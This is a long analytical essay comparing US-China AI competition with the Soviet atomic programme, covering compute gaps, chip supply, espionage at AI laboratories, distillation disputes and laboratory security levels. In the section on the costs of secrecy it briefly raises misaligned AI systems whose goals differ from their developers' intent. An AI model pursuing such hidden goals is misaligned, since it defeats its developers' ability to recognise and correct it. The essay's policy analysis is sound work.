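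In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and AI leaders had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that the best American models still had a large lead in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved breaking into browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

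### The gap in compute

The gap in hardware is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips probably filled the buildings. The site's estimated capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

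This ratio can be converted into a time lag, though Cottier and Bye do not do so. Epoch AI's list of record holders shows that the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger was about 27 months behind in November 2026. Even with 141,000, it would have been at least 21 months behind, because the record had reached 200,000 by February 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about three years after the record passed that level.

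National totals depend heavily on what one counts. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), SemiAnalysis, which sells such data, estimates that data centre capacity will reach over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in America by the end of 2026. That would give China more than 40 percent of the American total, but many of these data centres do not house AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce AI chips with about one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

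### What "catching up" means

Gordin complained that forecasters did not say what "having the bomb" meant, and the same complaint applies to forecasts of China's AI progress. Estimates of how far behind China is range from two months to more than two years.

| Meaning of "catching up" | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a released American model on tests the Chinese developer chose | DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI, April 2026 | About 2 months |
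| Matching a released model on cyber tasks | UK AISI, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Matching a released model across five fields | CAISI, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Matching an unreleased American model | No public measurement | Unknown |
| Matching the largest AI data centre | Calculated from Epoch AI's figures, November 2026 | About 27 months |
| Matching total chip output | Somala and Bye, September 2026 | A factor of 25, with no date in sight |

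The gap between American and Chinese models before release depends on how long each side waits to release them. If an American laboratory holds a model for three months and a Chinese laboratory holds a comparable one for one month, an eight-month gap between releases means a ten-month gap between the laboratories. CAISI compares only public models, so it cannot determine how much to add to the release gap.

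A gap in months also does not show whether a lead is growing. Hendrycks and Schmidt suggest that the first country with AI that automates AI research could gain an expanding lead, an advantage the bomb did not offer because bombs do not help design better bombs. There is now some evidence of acceleration. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

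Suppose the leader doubles its pace while a rival eight months behind keeps to the old pace. A year later, a measurement like CAISI's, which counts the months since the leader was at the rival's current level, would show a gap of ten months. But the rival would need another 20 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. A lead could therefore grow a great deal while the published gap barely changed. This example is not a forecast, since Chinese laboratories can also use AI to speed up their research.

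Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Most people who now estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI have to guess how advanced both countries are, whereas American forecasters in 1949 knew how far their own country had got.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to counting months for a different reason. They want American companies to slow down for safety, so they ask how large the gap would be if that happened. Their answer depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A rival that depends on American models would slow down too. The Soviet project offers little guidance on this,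 because most of what it took from America was a finished design, and it did not need new deliveries to keep going.

### Chips as the new uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the longer paper behind the TIME essay, explicitly compares AI chips to uranium. Control of uranium let states limit the spread of the bomb, and the paper proposes that governments track AI chips in a similar way, largely to keep them from terrorists. It does not use the comparison to predict China's progress. The Soviet case suggests that anyone who does should be careful, because American analysts kept their low estimate of Soviet uranium supplies even when the Bitterfeld calcium contradicted it.

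Some forecasts about chips are worded just as confidently. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia and argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. The evidence on Huawei's output is good. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Epoch AI also tested what would happen if its supply figure were badly wrong, a check that the uranium estimates needed too. It found that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

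The weaker inference is from Huawei's output to China's models. Chinese laboratories also use chips outside China, as the Soviets used ore from outside the Soviet Union. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to lengthen from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. So chips limit Moonshot, but a count of Huawei's chips would miss much of what it uses. American policy can also change this limit. CFR estimates that exports of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

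The totals are also uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government lacks basic information about who uses the chips and for what.

The uranium shortage slowed the Soviet programme, but by much less than American analysts had allowed for. The chip shortage may likewise be slowing China's AI progress by less than expected. China's best models are four to eight months behind on most measures, while its largest data centres are more than two years behind, so the shortage has not put its models equally far behind. It may do more to limit how many people can use a Chinese model at once, or how many experiments a laboratory can run. The comparison between uranium and chips is not in any of these sources, and it could fail if the next generation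 of models needs training runs that only the largest sites can support.

### What direct testing can and cannot do

Anyone can test an open-weight model. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it had rented and reproduced one of the developer's scores to confirm that it had set the model up properly. Soviet boasts were much harder to check because no American could inspect a Soviet reactor. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", 21 months before the first Soviet test.

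This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it makes a four-year error about the present state of Chinese AI very unlikely. It helps less with forecasting future progress. Like the filter paper that picked up the debris of Joe-1, and unlike ORE's estimates, a test of a released model shows what a rival has already done. Testers would also lose this source if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their models' weights.

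Tests also would not reveal a change in how hard China is trying. In Stalin's case, effort was what American analysts most underrated. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and want to spread AI through industry, health care and government. If he is right, China has no crash programme comparable to the Soviet one, and present trends reflect that. A forecast that extends those trends assumes the policy will stay the same.

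### Overestimated rivals and the forecast of 1964

Rivals also sometimes turn out to be weaker than feared, which is the best reason not to rely on the 1949 comparison. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which never came close to building a bomb. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States had more. Langan Riekhof and Lin add the example of the 2002 intelligence estimate that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Analysts based this on Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons and his obstruction of inspectors, but American forces found no such programme after the invasion.

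Someone who chose the Iraqi case instead of the Soviet one would conclude that forecasters exaggerate, so a single case cannot show whether forecasts of Chinese AI are likely to be too high or too low. Both errors occurred because analysts let a prior belief decide how they read the evidence. In 1947 they read signs of a large Soviet programme as signs of a badly run one, and in 2002 they read Iraqi obstruction as proof of weapons. Institutional interests can also bias forecasts in either direction. Gordin notes that the US Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured early dates for the first Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured late dates.

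American forecasters were right about China's first atomic test in 1964, which, as Gordin points out, Washington announced a few weeks before it happened. Their task was easier than ORE's, because American satellites were by then photographing China and the forecast reached only weeks ahead. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be similarly visible, since it would need enormous amounts of computing and electricity. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of Horinger to estimate its cooling capacity to the megawatt and see that the fans were turning, but they could not tell which models, if any, Huawei's customers were training inside.

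## Atomic espionage in arguments about AI laboratory security, 2021 to 2026

### Ideas and scale

A spy could carry the implosion design on paper, but not a reactor or a separation plant. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 under the initials GAA, applies this difference to AI. It argues that spying will matter most if the leading laboratories are ahead because of a few easily conveyed ideas, and less if the scaling hypothesis is true. That hypothesis holds that present techniques will produce transformative AI once neural networks are large enough. If so, a country that had fallen behind would be short of chips and money, which stolen ideas would not replace.

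The essay qualifies this claim by noting that atomic spies also delivered engineering detail, including plant designs for the uranium works at Oak Ridge. A spy in an AI laboratory could likewise pass on how the laboratory prepares training data or assembles its computing power, which would help a rival even if scale matters most. Tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily write down, is harder to steal. The essay's example is research taste, a feel for which problems are worth pursuing. A rival could try to bring over the people who have it, but the Soviets did not trust the spies they brought home and so got only limited use out of them.

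Most of the atomic spies acted from ideology. Spying for money made little sense when the penalty could be decades in prison or death, though Soviet intelligence often paid its agents, which made it harder for the agents to stop. The essay predicts that money will matter more in AI, since private companies do most of the work and the penalties are lower. It also predicts that some spies will act from nationalism, or from the belief that software should be open. Fewer than 0.1 percent of Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union, so a laboratory can lose secrets even when nearly all its staff are loyal.

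### Aschenbrenner's case for security

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential series of essays that called for far tighter security at American laboratories. He wanted them to guard their model weights and algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a laboratory train better models with the same compute. His worst case was the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could run copies of it and wipe out the American lead. He did not think stealing the weights of GPT-4 would help China much.

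He considered algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem. He estimated that better methods make compute about 3.2 times as effective each year, which compounds to about ten times in two years and a hundred times in four. He also estimated that American export controls perhaps triple what compute costs Chinese laboratories. One year of leaked methods would therefore cancel the effect of the controls, but only if the Chinese laboratories would not have found the same improvements themselves.

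Aschenbrenner takes his main historical lesson from Leo Szilard, not from Fuchs. In 1940 Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly. He had no published result to correct him, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the project, which is probably too strong, since the project was small to begin with. The episode shows that scientists can hinder a rival by not publishing. It is weak evidence about keeping secrets from a state that recruits insiders, the aim of most of Aschenbrenner's proposals. The cases of Fuchs and Hall, in which American security failed, are a better test of that.

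### What has come to light since 2024

Aschenbrenner also forecast that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding's lawyer had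 told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, which fits GAA's point about lighter penalties in the private sector. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

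Ding began copying files in 2022, and Aschenbrenner had already cited the case as a warning, so it does not confirm the forecast. The lack of a proven leak doesn't refute it, because spies can go undetected for years, and investigators did not identify Fuchs until five years after he reached Los Alamos.

The forecast is also hard to judge from China's progress. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and Chinese models are only four to eight months behind on most measures. Leaks would explain the small gap, but so would published research, distillation or good Chinese engineers. Senator Johnson was right in 1949 to suspect that the Soviets had had help, but that does not show whether leaks helped China.

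In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, made the stronger claim that all the frontier laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". They had interviewed more than 100 specialists, most of whom they quote anonymously. Their most direct support for the claim is the assessment of one former defence official with counterintelligence experience. Laboratory insiders also told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and a former intelligence official said that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China. A former OpenAI researcher said that two security holes, which together would have let someone take the company's most valuable model, had stayed open for months. The public cases they cite include Ding's theft and attempts to trick OpenAI staff by email.

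This is good evidence that the laboratories were vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that China had penetrated all of them. The insiders' reports of stolen weights do not identify a model or a thief, so outsiders cannot check them. Harris and Harris also assume that China has passed the stolen methods to its own AI companies, though they admit they have no specific information about which ones.

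### What a rival would gain

| What the rival gets | What it still needs | Closest case from the 1940s |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips to run the model | A finished bomb, but one that the thief can copy and reuse |
| Algorithmic secrets | Compute, data and engineers to train its own model | The accounts of implosion from Fuchs and Hall |
| Designs for chips and data centres | Factories, construction and power | The plant designs for Oak Ridge |
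| Answers from a released model | A model of its own to train on them | The Smyth Report, which the Americans published themselves |

The Soviets still had to produce plutonium after stealing the bomb design, whereas stolen model weights would be a finished product. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights because they embody everything a developer has spent on compute, data and methods. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. A thief could therefore generate more than 11 trillion words for $78 million. Serving millions of users would still require chips that China is short of. Harris and Harris suggest that even after a theft, the United States could get better results from the same model by giving it more computing power.

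Algorithmic secrets are closer to what Fuchs supplied, because they tell a rival how to do the work but the rival must still do it. Researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could explain some of these secrets in ten minutes, and that a single one might make training ten times as efficient. Harris and Harris's public example is DeepSeek-V3, which they credit with a gain of more than ten times from three simple techniques, though a Chinese laboratory developed and published those techniques. Gains this large weaken GAA's contrast between ideas and scale, since making compute ten times as effective is equivalent to having ten times as many chips.

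Weights are also easier to guard than ideas. A frontier model fills terabytes and few employees need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can remember a model's design. Even so, RAND cites leaks of a Meta model's weights in 2023 and a Mistral model's in 2024, though it counts only one as a clear case of a frontier model leaking permanently.

### The distillation dispute

A laboratory can distil a rival's model by putting millions of questions to it and training its own model on the answers, without an insider or a break-in. Laboratories also routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

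In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation the "core" of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, Ruberry reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

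The agencies' advisory wrongly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind.

China denies the accusations. Its Ministry of Commerce said in July that there was no evidence for them and that American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, which is a fair point, because nobody can distil a model before they have access to it. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributed the gains of its K3 model to a new architecture, and that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked K3 on other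 grounds but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

The published numbers only count queries, so they don't measure how much the companies learned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's counts for mid-2026: more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot in three months, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks. That is roughly 1.6 million a day for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek and 250,000 for Moonshot. Moonshot, whose K3 caused the alarm in Washington, had the lowest rate.

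A better test of distillation's importance may be coming. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If other American companies can do the same, and distillation really is the core of Chinese development, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. If they keep pace, the agencies will have overstated its importance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that China can never get ahead by distilling, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Even if he is right, China could still stay close behind.

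### Security levels

RAND also devised the five-level scale that people now use to discuss laboratory security, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that the first level protects against hobby hackers and untargeted attacks. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable state agencies, which can assign more than a thousand people to an operation, work on it for years and combine hacking with recruited insiders and tampered hardware.

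Google DeepMind's security scale runs from zero to four and corresponds to RAND's. Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that the company placed itself at zero, though he thought it perhaps had the best security of any AI laboratory. A year later, researchers told Harris and Harris that security at the frontier laboratories had improved somewhat but still could not withstand an attack by a state. RAND had warned that companies would need to start investing at once, and Aschenbrenner expected the work to take years because it requires new hardware and changes to how data centres are built.

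### The costs of secrecy

GAA concludes that people who worry about AI safety should oppose espionage whichever side they favour. The essay cites a model of technology races in which the danger is greatest when the rivals are hostile and the leader is only slightly ahead, and spying tends to cause both conditions. In a later model, a close race can sometimes be safer, because a rival far behind may gamble on cutting corners on safety. GAA thinks the added hostility from spying matters more than this possible benefit, but also sets out much of the case against strict secrecy.

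Part of that case comes from the Manhattan Project. Groves worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut it off. Its security kept politicians and the public uninformed, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, but it did not keep out Soviet spies. Wellerstein warns other fields that controls, once in place, "don't go away fast" and may not stop a technology from spreading. He would consider secrecy only for information that others are unlikely to discover independently, that could do far more harm than good, and that someone can effectively control. By that test, model weights are a better candidate for secrecy than algorithms, because no rival will reproduce the exact file by chance, while DeepSeek and Moonshot can invent training methods.

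Strict vetting can also drive talent to a rival. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. The risk is larger in AI, because by some counts nearly half of the top researchers come from China. Harris and Harris acknowledge how much American AI owes to Chinese researchers, but they argue that Beijing can put pressure on anyone with family there. They want faster and more thorough clearances, and a wider version of the scheme that lets American national laboratories hire foreigners. Hall and Greenglass were both American, so screening by nationality would not have caught them.

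Secrecy also shuts out people who might notice problems. GAA fears that secrecy would make misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, harder to recognise. Katzke and Futerman, in AI Frontiers, add that a secret military programme would lose the open research and wide collaboration that hard safety problems need. They also expect a rival to notice such a programme from its electricity use or, failing that, from the movements of leading researchers. That is a strong objection to hiding a project's existence but a weaker one to guarding its weights, because a rival can see a data centre from space without being able to copy the weights inside.

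Advocates of security reply that the drawbacks are smaller than critics think. Aschenbrenner notes that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. Trading firms, however, seldom face a foreign intelligence service. He estimates that only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He would also accept a 10 percent slowdown to protect the rest of the lead. Over a year, a laboratory would lose about 1.2 months of progress, so if it had an eight-month lead, the measures would make up for the delay by saving 15 percent of that lead. A single company might still refuse because its American competitors would gain on it, so Aschenbrenner wants the government involved.

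Other advocates would limit secrecy to where it matters most. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that the fifth level would apply only to the small groups working directly with the most sensitive components, since most laboratory work does not require reading the full weights. Arnold (2025), a longtime critic of excessive government secrecy, takes a similar view in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and treat the most dangerous ones, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. He does not say how a model or method would stop being secret, the problem Wellerstein warned about.
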